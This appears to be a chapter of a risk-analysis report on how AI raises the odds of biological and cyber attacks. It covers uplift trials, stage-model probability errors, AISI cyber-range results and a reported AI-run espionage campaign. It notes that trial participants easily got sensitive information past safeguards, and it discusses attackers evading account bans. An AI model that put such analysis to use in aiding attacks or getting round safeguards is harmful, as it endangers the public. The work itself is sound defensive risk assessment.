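Cell culture was the easiest of the three core tasks for novices. Perfect help there could have multiplied the number of finishers by at most 1.8, because more than half of novices passed without AI. The bottlenecks were cloning and virus production, where AI made no measurable difference. If the AI group had done as well as the internet group on the later tasks, its lead in cell culture would have produced about six finishers instead of five.

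The 0.63 in the second row is based on only nine people, so it may be due to chance. Selection may also contribute, as in the earlier example of novices and experts. If AI helped some weaker participants complete cell culture, that alone would lower the second ratio.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent.

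The model's estimate of the gain for completing the sequence of three core tasks is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the estimate of 1.4 to each task and multiplying would give a gain of 2.9, with a range from 0.4 to 18 if the ends of the interval are multiplied in the same way. But 1.4 is a prediction for an average new task, and it doesn't imply that AI helps equally with each of the three.

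### What 153 people can reveal

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Specialists and professional forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because only 6.6 percent of the internet group finished, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have put the AI group's completion rate at about 12 percent. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, which would have put that rate at about 17 percent, roughly one time in four.

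The observed ratio of 0.79 has a wide interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it can't rule out that AI doubled a small chance of success. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst case, because AI systems have improved and people are getting better at using them.

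### Novices at a screen

Zhang and colleagues gave novices similar AI systems from 2025 and found a much larger effect. Their 57 participants answered questions and solved problems from eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had answered, but the comparison favours the novices because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

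The AI systems often scored higher alone than the novices using them. The novices ignored good answers or didn't ask the right questions, so an AI system's benchmark score can overstate how much it will help a novice. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory.

The factor of 4.16 measures correct answers, while the factor of 1.4 measures finished tasks, and novices who start with very few correct answers have a lot of room to improve. Still, an analyst who applied the on-screen result to production would probably overestimate the uplift there. On-screen tests suit the stages that depend mostly on knowledge, such as planning and design.

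### Scoring written plans along a chain

Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 participants, many more than the studies of 2024 had, to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 139 who worked on biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 and planned the last five steps of the eight-step chain.

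One group planned with AI from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. This design measures separately how much AI helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. Gupta and colleagues call an uplift material only if it appears in both comparisons on the same measure. Each increase must be statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the scale, for instance 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent.

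In biology, no measure at any step met this test. Radiological weapons were the only type for which AI provided material uplift. Specialists rated the AI system's instructions as equal to an expert's or better in 19 percent of the biological cases, compared with 69 percent of the chemical ones. They judged that the average AI-assisted biological plan had about a 7 percent chance of ending in a release and a 2.6 percent chance of causing the intended 100 casualties. (Each figure is the lower of the averages given by the technical and the security specialists.)

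The 10-point rule can miss an increase that matters over a whole chain of steps. Suppose AI raised the chance of success at each of the five steps from 50 to 59 percent. The chance of passing all five would rise from 3.1 to 7.1 percent, or 2.3 times the baseline, yet neither the individual steps nor the whole chain would gain 10 points. And if assisted plans have only a 7 percent chance of ending in a release, AI can't have added 10 points to that chance. The result for biology is therefore stronger evidence against large gains at single steps than against a large relative gain over the whole chain.

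The percentages are the specialists' opinions about what would happen. Amazon, which developed the AI system, added safeguards where the study had shown uplift, and a repeat of the test no longer showed uplift above the threshold.

### A protein model on the same chain

Specialised biology models are a concern as well as general chatbots. The protein model ESM3 fills in missing information about a protein's sequence, structure or function. Qureshi and colleagues thought it could make the design, build, learn and weaponisation stages easier. Design and learn are mostly computer work, where ESM3 can screen many variants and suggest why some fail. Build and weaponisation also need laboratory work, which ESM3 doesn't do.

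The smallest version of ESM3 is free to download, while its developer offers the larger versions only through a service with safety filters. But users need to know enough biology to request the right protein and use the result, so ESM3 may help trained people more than the novices in the trials above.

Because the ratings are subjective, they can only suggest where a trial should look for uplift. Qureshi and colleagues also report the opposing view of Peppin and colleagues, that a biological tool must affect the whole chain before it adds much to the real risk. Under the chain rule, this requirement is too strict, but the objection is fair if a much harder stage remains and ESM3 doesn't help with it.

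### Tests of the newest systems

The largest AI companies now mostly test whether AI can stand in for experts. In July 2026, Anthropic said it treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. A month earlier, it had been less sure that Claude Mythos 5 could not help make novel ones, and it thought that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic assumes its systems can help people with basic training and asks whether they can replace or greatly speed up specialised researchers.

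*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. Graders considered no participant's plan both highly improved by AI and credible to carry out. The AI system tended to favor complicated approaches over practical ones and couldn't reliably identify which would work. A test of separate stages could easily miss this weakness in judging the plan as a whole.

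OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the company's first system to reach its highest risk level for cyberattacks, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Notebookcheck reported that its rating for biology and chemistry stayed one level lower, at High. These ratings apply to a system as a whole, and an analyst can't turn them into a probability for production or release. A company that assumes its systems help novices can put safeguards in place without waiting for proof, but it also has less reason to measure the stages at which its systems help.

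### Stages without a physical test

The studies cover the chain very unevenly:

| Stage | Evidence from written or on-screen work | Evidence from physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | OpenAI; Mouton and colleagues | None needed |
| Acquisition | OpenAI; Gupta and colleagues; Anthropic's trial of 2025 | None |
| Production | OpenAI; Gupta and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues, with a harmless virus |
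| Formulation and weaponization | OpenAI; Gupta and colleagues | None |
| Release | OpenAI; Gupta and colleagues | None |
| Avoiding detection | Gupta and colleagues | None |

Researchers leave most of the physical stages untested because realistic tests would be dangerous or impossible. Testing weaponization or release would mean developing part of a weapon. Testing acquisition would mean having novices try to obtain dangerous material, so Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory. Avoiding detection depends on how the police and intelligence services respond, which no laboratory can reproduce. Even written tests carry a risk, because every trial increases the number of people who have studied how to make a biological weapon. OpenAI kept its trial small partly for this reason, so it could detect only very large effects.

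Researchers have also not tested how mistakes at one stage affect the next. Hong and colleagues gave participants ready-made DNA for the virus task, so a cloning mistake could not affect that task. Aum Shinrikyo failed because it did not notice an earlier mistake and released a harmless strain. To test whether AI would help an attacker catch such a mistake, researchers would have to let novices carry their own results, good or bad, from one harmless task to the next.

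## When one assistant helps at every stage

The trials described so far mostly measure help with one stage at a time, but an attacker can use the same AI assistant throughout an attack. An assistant that is unusually good at finding a way into a network is probably also good at spreading through it. Successes at different stages therefore tend to occur in the same attempts, and an analyst who ignores this will usually underestimate the attacker's chance of completing the attack.

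### Where independence enters the calculation

The chain rule holds whether or not the stages are independent, but an analyst who multiplies the results of separate stage tests assumes they are independent.

A stage model can also assume independence in how it handles uncertainty, where the assumption is easier to miss. Suppose an analyst doesn't know how capable the assistant is and gives each stage a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws the values independently, the assistant can be very good at stage 2 and very bad at stage 3 in the same round. The simulation then treats the analyst's doubts about the stages as unrelated, although they are all doubts about one assistant.

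### One unknown capability behind five stages

Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker relies on an AI assistant for all of them. The analyst thinks the assistant is equally likely to be weak, passing each stage 30 percent of the time, or strong, passing each stage 90 percent of the time. For either type of assistant, success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

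A weak assistant completes the attack with probability 0.3 to the fifth power, or 0.24 percent, and a strong one with probability 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59.0 percent, for an average of 29.6 percent. An analyst who averages the stage probabilities first gets 60 percent for each stage and only 7.8 percent, or 0.6 to the fifth power, for the whole attack.

The chain rule gives the correct answer here too, because each success is evidence that the assistant is strong:

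| Stage | Chance of passing, ignoring earlier stages | Chance of passing, given success at all earlier stages | Chance that the assistant is strong, after this success too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 60% | 84.0% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 60% | 87.9% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 60% | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| Product of the five stages | 7.8% | 29.6% | |

The result holds for any number of stages and any spread of capability, provided that a more capable assistant is at least as good at every stage. Take two stages, and write p(c) and q(c) for the chances that an assistant of capability c passes them. Pick two assistants at random, with capabilities c and d. The more capable one does at least as well at both stages, so the two differences below never have opposite signs:

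(p(c) − p(d)) × (q(c) − q(d)) ≥ 0

Multiplying out gives:

p(c)q(c) + p(d)q(d) − p(c)q(d) − p(d)q(c) ≥ 0

Now average over all possible pairs. The terms p(c)q(c) and p(d)q(d) each become the average of the product. The terms p(c)q(d) and p(d)q(c) each become the product of the averages, because the choice of one assistant has no bearing on the choice of the other. Dividing by two leaves:

average of (p × q) ≥ (average of p) × (average of q)

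The same argument covers a third stage if we treat p × q as the chance of passing a single stage, since that product also rises with capability. Repeating this step extends the argument to any number of stages.

The gap depends on how much capability varies. If the two assistants passed each stage 50 and 70 percent of the time, the correct figure would be 10.0 percent, not far above 7.8 percent. An attack can't succeed more often than its hardest stage, so if each stage succeeds 60 percent of the time on average, the whole attack can't succeed more than 60 percent of the time, however strongly the stages are linked.

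The inequality can reverse if assistants have opposite strengths. Suppose one assistant passes stage 1 nine times in ten and stage 2 three times in ten, and another passes stage 1 three times in ten and stage 2 nine times in ten. Each completes both stages 27 percent of the time, while multiplying the average pass rates gives 36 percent.

The correction also applies only when the analyst is uncertain about the assistant's capability. Tests of one particular assistant hold that capability fixed. If it passes each of the five stages 90 percent of the time in separate tests, 59.0 percent is the right estimate of its chance of passing all five, unless something else links the stages, such as the attacker's skill or the quality of the target's defences.

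When attackers share an assistant, their chances of success also rise and fall together. If 1,000 attackers all use the same assistant, about 2 succeed if it is weak and about 590 if it is strong. If each attacker's assistant were independently and equally likely to be weak or strong, about 296 would succeed. The expected number is also 296 for a shared assistant with the same odds, but the actual number will be close to either 2 or 590, so defenders who prepare for 296 will have prepared for too many or too few.

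### The multiple-stage fallacy

Averaging before multiplying is one form of what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the website Arbital, called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that must all happen before an event, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. Yudkowsky's example was an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to 1.6 percent. Trump won the nomination the following year.

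Yudkowsky gave three reasons why such products come out too low. People don't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect success at the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five stages has shown strengths that the forecaster didn't credit him with, so his chance at the sixth should be well above half. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1. And they leave out ways of reaching the outcome that don't pass through every listed stage.

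The example is weaker than the reasons, because events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. People also make the opposite mistake when they don't break an event down. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States as more likely than a break in relations alone, which is impossible because the first event includes the second. A detailed story can make an attack seem likely, and writing down a probability for each step is a good way to resist that effect.

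In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues defend decomposition on practical grounds. Narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones, and separate estimates show where experts disagree and which stage most needs better evidence. They also acknowledge that when a stage is divided too finely, experts may each imagine a different way of completing it, and the combined estimates may not describe a coherent attack. An expert who judges a larger step as a whole can allow for routes that nobody wrote down.

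Yudkowsky's three reasons are objections to the numbers people multiply, not to multiplication itself. An analyst can check those numbers by asking the same experts for the chance that the whole attack succeeds, as Gupta and colleagues did for their written plans. If that answer is far above the product, the experts have contradicted themselves and should revise one or the other.

### Conditioning on the previous stage and a test score

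SaferAI's nine cyberattack models turn AI test scores into estimates of risk. To try to account for dependence between tactics, Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely a tactic is to succeed, given that the previous tactic succeeded and given the AI system's score on a benchmark.

They argue that conditioning on the previous tactic alone is enough, because a failure anywhere ends the attack. This is correct if success at one stage implies success at all those before it, as when a program can contact the intruder's server only after the intruder has got in and installed it. But an expert may read the question more narrowly, as being only about the previous stage. On that reading, in the example with weak and strong assistants, the first stage has a 60 percent chance of success and each later one 75 percent. The product is 19.0 percent, which is better than 7.8 percent but still well below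 the correct 29.6 percent, because it uses only one earlier success as evidence when several are available. The narrow reading is especially easy to make here because, as Murray and colleagues note, the tactics in the calculation need not follow the order of the attack, and a tactic may occur several times.

The benchmark score can remove more of the dependence between stages. If it showed exactly which assistant the attacker had, the analyst could multiply the separate stage estimates and get the correct figure for that assistant, either 59.0 or 0.24 percent. Murray and colleagues say one reason to use the score is that it helps explain why the stages are correlated.

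A real benchmark score is only a partial guide to how strong the assistant is. Suppose an assistant with a high score has an 80 percent chance of being strong. The correct probability for the whole attack is then 47.3 percent, while multiplying the average stage probabilities, which are now 78 percent, gives 28.9 percent. The score narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Cybench is an even weaker guide now that the newest AI systems all score close to the maximum. Benchmark scores also don't measure the attacker's skill or the weakness of the target's defences, both of which affect several stages at once.

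Anterola and colleagues define each stage probability in their biological chain separately for each level of attacker, from novices to state programmes, so the probabilities already reflect a team's general laboratory skill. Their cyber chain doesn't distinguish between levels of attacker. They also say that experts still dispute whether conditional estimates capture the dependence between stages, and that their paper doesn't settle the matter.

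### How the simulation treats correlation

In each round, SaferAI's simulation uses one expert's ranges and draws a separate value from the range for each stage. It therefore captures disagreement between experts but not a single expert's uncertainty about the AI system as a whole.

If one expert is sure that the assistant is weak and every stage has a 30 percent chance of success, and another is sure that it is strong and every stage has a 90 percent chance, the simulation uses one expert's estimates in each round. This gives the correct average of 29.6 percent. If instead a single expert thinks the two cases are equally likely, and the computer draws a value for each stage separately, the average is 7.8 percent. The information about the assistant is the same, but the averages differ by a factor of nearly four because two experts disagree in one case and a single expert is undecided in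 the other.

Separate draws also make the worst outcomes look too rare. The undecided expert believes there is an even chance that the assistant completes the attack 59 percent of the time. The simulation produces that rate only when all five draws come out at 90 percent, which happens in 1 round in 32. Murray and colleagues use their simulation to show the average and the spread of possible damage, and this error would affect both.

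Their methodology paper describes ways to handle a common cause. An analyst can add a "parent node" to the diagram, such as the attacker's skill, that influences several stages. When nobody can identify the common cause, the analyst can use a copula, a formula that makes quantities vary together without changing their individual distributions. Murray and colleagues write in one passage that they left these methods out of their cyber example for simplicity, but in another they describe common parents as their way of handling shared causes such as skill. In the published network, the shared parents are benchmark scores, and none represents skill.

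The same issue affects the other factors in the risk calculation. Murray and colleagues don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect more people to attack as success becomes more likely. Suppose a weak assistant leads to 20 attempts a year and a strong one to 100. The expected number of successes is then about 29.5 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts (60) by the average chance of success (29.6 percent) gives only 17.8.

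### The 32-step cyber range

A cyber range avoids these problems because the AI system has to carry out a whole attack, with each step starting from what it achieved before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes an AISI chart with nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

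Folkerts and others at the institute described the range in a 2026 paper, from which Anterola and colleagues take many of their figures. The table combines those figures with later results from AISI. Except for GPT-4o's, the averages are for runs of up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI system reads and writes.

| AI system | Date | Average steps completed (of 32) | Runs that completed all 32 |
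|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 (OpenAI) or 3 of 10 (AISI) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not given | 6 of 10 |

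The first version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first system to finish the range. The newer version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no system had done before. These results came before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

Anterola and colleagues report that raising the token budget from 10 to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. They describe this as a rise in the chance of success, but no system had finished the range before Mythos Preview, so the gain must have been in the number of steps completed. A result of "0 of 10" therefore applies only to the budget tested, and a system that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion.

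The token budget also affects how to interpret a result of zero successes. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million. Anterola and colleagues estimate its chance of success at below 5 percent, as they do for the systems with no successes in ten runs. So few runs can't support an estimate that low, because a system with a true 25 percent chance of success would still fail all ten runs about one time in 18.

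Similar caution applies to the rise from 3 to 6 completions, which AISI describes as evidence that a later version of the same AI system can be notably more capable. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large, in either direction, could still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of real improvement. The shift from no completions to several is also hard to attribute to chance, since the average number of steps rose too.

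The range illustrates the multiple-stage fallacy well. To complete 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs, a system must pass each step about 98.4 percent of the time on average, given that it has passed the earlier ones. An expert who estimated a generous-sounding 90 percent for every step would have predicted success in 3.4 percent of runs.

### A sevenfold gap

Anterola and colleagues compare the range with a stage model. For a criminal group that tries to take over a company's network, they list these conditional probabilities:

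| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 |
| Execution | 0.50 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 |
| Collection | 0.90 |
| Exfiltration | 0.85 |
| Impact | 0.80 |
| Whole attack | 0.084 |

Mythos Preview, however, completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues treat 0.084 and 0.60 as two estimates of the same quantity and leave the gap as an "open modelling question". They use 0.60 to calculate harm. Using 0.084 instead would lower their estimate of the yearly damage that AI would add through ransomware and data theft against large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

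Dependence between stages, which Anterola and colleagues say they neglected, is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. They define the stage values as conditional, and if that is right, the product of the values is exact and dependence can't raise it. If the values are instead averages for separate stages, dependence could raise the result, but never above the smallest value, which is 0.50 for execution. Even reaching 0.50 would require every attempt that passed execution to pass all the other stages too. Ten runs can't distinguish a chance of 0.50 from one of 0.60, but a link that strong between such different tasks is implausible.

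A likelier explanation is that the stage values describe criminals without AI. Anterola and colleagues took them from SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack on a smaller firm, and the values for initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact match that model's baseline. If so, 0.084 is an estimate of what a criminal gang could do without AI, 0.60 is what a strong AI system did in a test, and part of the gap is uplift.

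The two figures also concern different attacks. The stage values come from a ransomware attack, while the range ends with the takeover of a network. Murray and colleagues expect AI to help a ransomware gang most with initial access and execution, but the hardest parts of the range are lateral movement and exfiltration. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and try other values for these two stages, from 0.50 to 0.80 for lateral movement and from 0.70 to 0.95 for exfiltration. The product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12, so errors in these two stages alone can't explain the gap.

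The range also leaves out difficulties that the stage values include. The attacker starts at the point of initial access, on a fixed route, and doesn't have to find a way in. Removing the 0.60 for initial access raises the stage model's result to 0.14 and narrows the gap from about sevenfold to just over fourfold. The range has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its builders also placed weaknesses in the network in a sequence that leads to the end, so a complete route always exists, which may not be true in a real company.

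Finally, the stage values are judgements, while 0.60 was measured in ten runs and has a 95 percent interval of 0.26 to 0.88. Experts who are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1 would lower the product, as Yudkowsky warned. SaferAI's values also rest on reports of real attacks, so it's unclear how much this reluctance affects them.

The comparison therefore can't show how strongly the stages depend on one another. A better test would use the same AI system and the same network for both figures. Researchers would start some runs at each milestone, with the earlier work already done correctly, and multiply the pass rates. They would compare the product with the share of runs that start from the beginning and finish. A share higher than the product would show that success at one stage goes with success at later ones, beyond what the system's measured ability explains, while a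 lower share would show that mistakes accumulate.

### Errors that carry forward

Dependence between stages can also hurt the attacker. Aum Shinrikyo's harmless strain passed through every later stage without anyone noticing, and no amount of skill at release could have made up for it. A test that gives participants correct materials at the start of each stage can't detect this kind of failure.

Suppose an attacker completes the first of two stages cleanly 30 percent of the time, completes it with a hidden flaw another 30 percent, and fails it otherwise. The second stage succeeds 80 percent of the time after clean work and 10 percent after flawed work. The whole attack then succeeds 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 27 percent, of the time. An analyst who counts both kinds of completion as success at the first stage, and tests the second stage only with clean materials, estimates 0.6 × 0.8, or 48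 percent.

Murray and colleagues recognise this limit in their own models, which treat each tactic as either a success or a failure. They give the example of an intruder who gets into a network but reveals identifying information on the way. The attack continues, but the intruder is more likely to fail later when trying to evade the defenders. AISI's ranges don't capture this either, because an AI system isn't penalised for setting off alarms early. The rate of 6 in 10 could therefore overstate success in a defended network even if every step were realistic.

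Relying on one assistant may make such errors harder to catch. If an attacker asks the assistant to check its own earlier advice, it may repeat the mistake, because whatever caused the error is still there. A human colleague can help check a calculation because they have different habits and knowledge, but another AI system would help only if it tends to make different mistakes.

### A refusal or ban that affects the whole attack

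An attacker who depends on one AI assistant for everything may lose help at every stage if the company refuses requests or closes the account. Murray and colleagues suggest accounting for such safeguards by multiplying the estimate for the attack by a single factor, the chance that the attacker gets full access to the AI system's capabilities. They left this factor out of their own models, which assume full access.

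A stage model should count the effect of safeguards on access to the assistant only once, outside the chain of stages. Suppose safeguards keep half of all attackers from using a strong assistant, and those attackers give up. The probability that the whole attack succeeds then falls by half, from 59.0 to 29.5 percent. Applying the one-half to each of the five stages would count the same obstacle five times, dividing the probability by 32 and giving 1.8 percent.

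A ban partway through an attack lowers the attacker's chance of success more than a refusal that affects a single request. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the attacker passes each one 90 percent of the time with the strong assistant and 30 percent of the time without it. If the company refuses help at each stage with a probability of 20 percent, and each refusal affects only that stage, the average chance of passing a stage is 78 percent and the attack succeeds 28.9 percent of the time. If the company instead closes the account with the same probability at each stage, and the attacker has no help from then on, the attack succeeds 22.1 percent of the time.

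These figures assume that the attacker can't open another account or switch to another AI system. An attacker who can quickly do either loses little more from a ban than from a refusal. A ban also has less effect if it comes late in the attack, because the attacker has fewer stages left to complete unaided.

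## Repeated, skipped and simultaneous stages

Most of the calculations so far give an attacker one try at each stage. Real intruders retry after a failure, skip stages when they already have what they need, and work on several stages at once. Security specialists raised these objections to the 2011 kill chain long before AI systems could carry out attacks. Accounting for some of these behaviors hardly changes the estimate of an attacker's chances, while accounting for others changes it by a factor of ten.

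### Criticisms of the 2011 chain

Giora Engel argued in 2014, in Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, that Lockheed Martin's model mostly describes how intruders get in. Its first six phases take relatively little time, while the seventh can take months and thousands of small steps. The installation phase matters only if the attacker uses malware, and many intruders log in without it. Engel thought the first three phases were of no practical use because defenders can't influence what an attacker does out of their sight. He advised anyone who kept the chain to concentrate on its last phase.

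Insiders can also skip stages. In a talk at the 2016 Black Hat security conference, *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, Malone quotes Patrick Reidy's remark that the kill chain suits external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who steals files already has a password and a reason to be on the network, and doesn't need to deliver or install anything. A criminal who buys a stolen password is in nearly the same position.

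Malone's solution was to add two more chains after the original seven phases. In the internal chain, the intruder explores the network and gains control of more of it. The third chain covers the systems the intruder wants to manipulate, such as a bank's payment software. Reconnaissance and exploitation each occur three times. Malone also drew the attack as a spiral and as a tree, in which the intruder runs into dead ends until one branch reaches the objective.

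The original chain can be defended against some of Engel's criticisms. Staff of a US Senate committee used its seven phases to analyse the theft of customer data from the American retailer Target, and they identified several phases at which the company's controls had failed to stop or detect the thieves. Engel had named the same theft that year among the attacks that had outgrown the model. Engel's dismissal of the first three phases also goes too far, since Lockheed Martin's team blocked one of the 2009 intrusions against the company at delivery after recognising how the intruders had packed the file.

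Insiders and attackers who buy passwords skip the stage of getting in, which an analyst can represent by setting that stage's probability to 1. If an ordinary attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting in and a 20 percent chance of completing the rest of the attack, the overall chance of success is 2 percent, compared with 20 percent for an attacker who already has a working password. Sellers' failed attempts to obtain passwords reduce the number for sale, so the analyst should count those failures there and not again in the buyer's chance of success.

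### What a fixed order is needed for

Tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue can be repeated, skipped or used in a different order. A different order doesn't change the product of the conditional probabilities, but a repeated stage does, so the analyst has to know how many times each stage occurs. An intruder with a 65 percent chance of crossing each of three internal barriers has only a 27 percent chance of crossing all three, so the analyst also has to know whether an expert's estimate of 65 percent for lateral movement refers to one barrier or all three.

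Other uses of a chain depend on order:

| Use | Does it need an order? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying conditional probabilities | No | The product is the same whichever stage comes first |
| Inferring what an intruder has already done | Yes | Evidence of a later phase points to earlier ones only if the intruder can't skip them |
| Early warning | Yes | An early phase gives time to react only if the harmful phases come later |
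| Choosing a defence that stops later stages | Yes | Blocking a stage protects only what the intruder hasn't done yet |
| Estimating how long an attack takes | Partly | Stages that depend on each other add up; the others can overlap |

Even for these uses, an analyst seldom needs to put the stages in a strict sequence and can instead record just which stages depend on others. An intruder can't control a machine remotely before some code or account gives access to it, but can study the company's staff and prepare malware at the same time. If those two jobs take ten and six days, doing them at the same time takes ten days instead of sixteen.

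### Retries

Let p be the chance that a single try at a stage succeeds, and d the chance that a failed try ends the attack, for instance because it alerts the defenders. Suppose the attacker can otherwise try as often as they like, and call the chance of eventually passing the stage S. The first try succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails without ending the attack, and the attacker is back where they started:

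S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.5, the chance of completing five such stages depends heavily on d:

| Chance that a failure ends the attack (d) | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of passing five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 13.2% |
| 0.2 | 83.3% | 40.2% |

A few tries per stage give the attacker most of this benefit. At d = 0.2, the chance of completing all five stages is 16.8 percent with a limit of two tries per stage and 28.9 percent with a limit of three.

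The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A single try has odds of p/(1 − p), and unlimited retries divide those odds by d. Making failures half as likely to end the attack therefore has the same effect as doubling the odds of each try. An AI system could provide this uplift without getting any better at the stage itself, and a test that allows only one try would miss it. AISI's 32-step cyber range errs the other way by letting an AI system that sets off alarms keep trying until its token budget runs out.

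The formula assumes that tries are alike and independent. Suppose half of all companies are weak at a given stage, so that each try succeeds 90 percent of the time, and half are strong, so that each try succeeds 10 percent of the time. The average chance of success on the first try is still 50 percent, but a failed try suggests that the company is strong and that the next try will probably fail too. At d = 0.2, the attacker passes the stage at 97.8 percent of weak companies and 35.7 percent of strong ones. The average is 66.8 percent, compared with the 83.3 percent that the formula gives.

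Over five stages, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attack's chance of success, which it puts at 40.2 percent. If a company's strength at one stage is unrelated to its strength at the others, the attack succeeds 13.3 percent of the time. If the same companies are weak at every stage, it succeeds 45.1 percent of the time, because the dependence between stages now helps the attacker.

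Attackers and defenders also learn from failed attempts. An intruder who reads an error message may do better on the next try, and a defender who notices the attempt may close that route.

To benefit from repeating a stage, attackers must also notice that they have failed. Aum Shinrikyo made several releases over the years, but repeating a release with a harmless strain doesn't make success more likely.

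### Time inside the network

An intruder who makes no mistakes can also be found by staying too long. Malone's rule is that defenders win if they can detect and remove an intruder in less time than the intruder needs to reach the objective. He estimates in his slides how long each stage takes after the first break-in. Exploring the network takes one to two weeks or more. Learning how the target systems work and building tools to manipulate them each take between a week and three months. The other six stages together take three to five days, and the last of them takes one second.

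These estimates total 24 days to about six and a half months, nearly all of it spent on reading, mapping and programming. They come from one specialist who simulated attacks for clients, and they predate today's AI systems.

If defenders are equally likely to find the intruder on any day and need 30 days on average, the chance of staying hidden for t days is e^(−t/30). For Malone's fastest attack, which takes 24 days, that chance is 45 percent. If AI cut the three slow stages from 21 days to one, the attack would take about four days and the chance would rise to 87 percent, even if the intruder were no more likely to succeed at any single stage.

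The calculation assumes that the intruder is equally likely to be found on every day of the period. Malone notes that defenders can't detect the building of tools, because the intruder works offline, although they may still find the backdoor left in the network during that time. Working faster can also make an intruder more conspicuous. In this example, the benefit of speed disappears if the intruder becomes 5.7 times as likely to be found on any given day.

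### An espionage campaign, phase by phase

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation in which people handed most of the stages to AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding assistant, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state, broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that people mainly chose targets and approved the move to the next phase.

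| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Nearly all the work, on several targets at once | Gave general directions |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Found and tested them | Approved their use in an attack |
| 4. Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
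| 5. Collecting data | Searched the data and sorted it by value | Approved what to take out |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the whole operation | Used the records to resume work or pass it on |

The numbering of the phases is misleading about their order, because the AI wrote its records during all of them, not only at the end, and could be exploring one organisation's network while attacking another's. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams could start in the middle of the chain, as a criminal who buys a password can.

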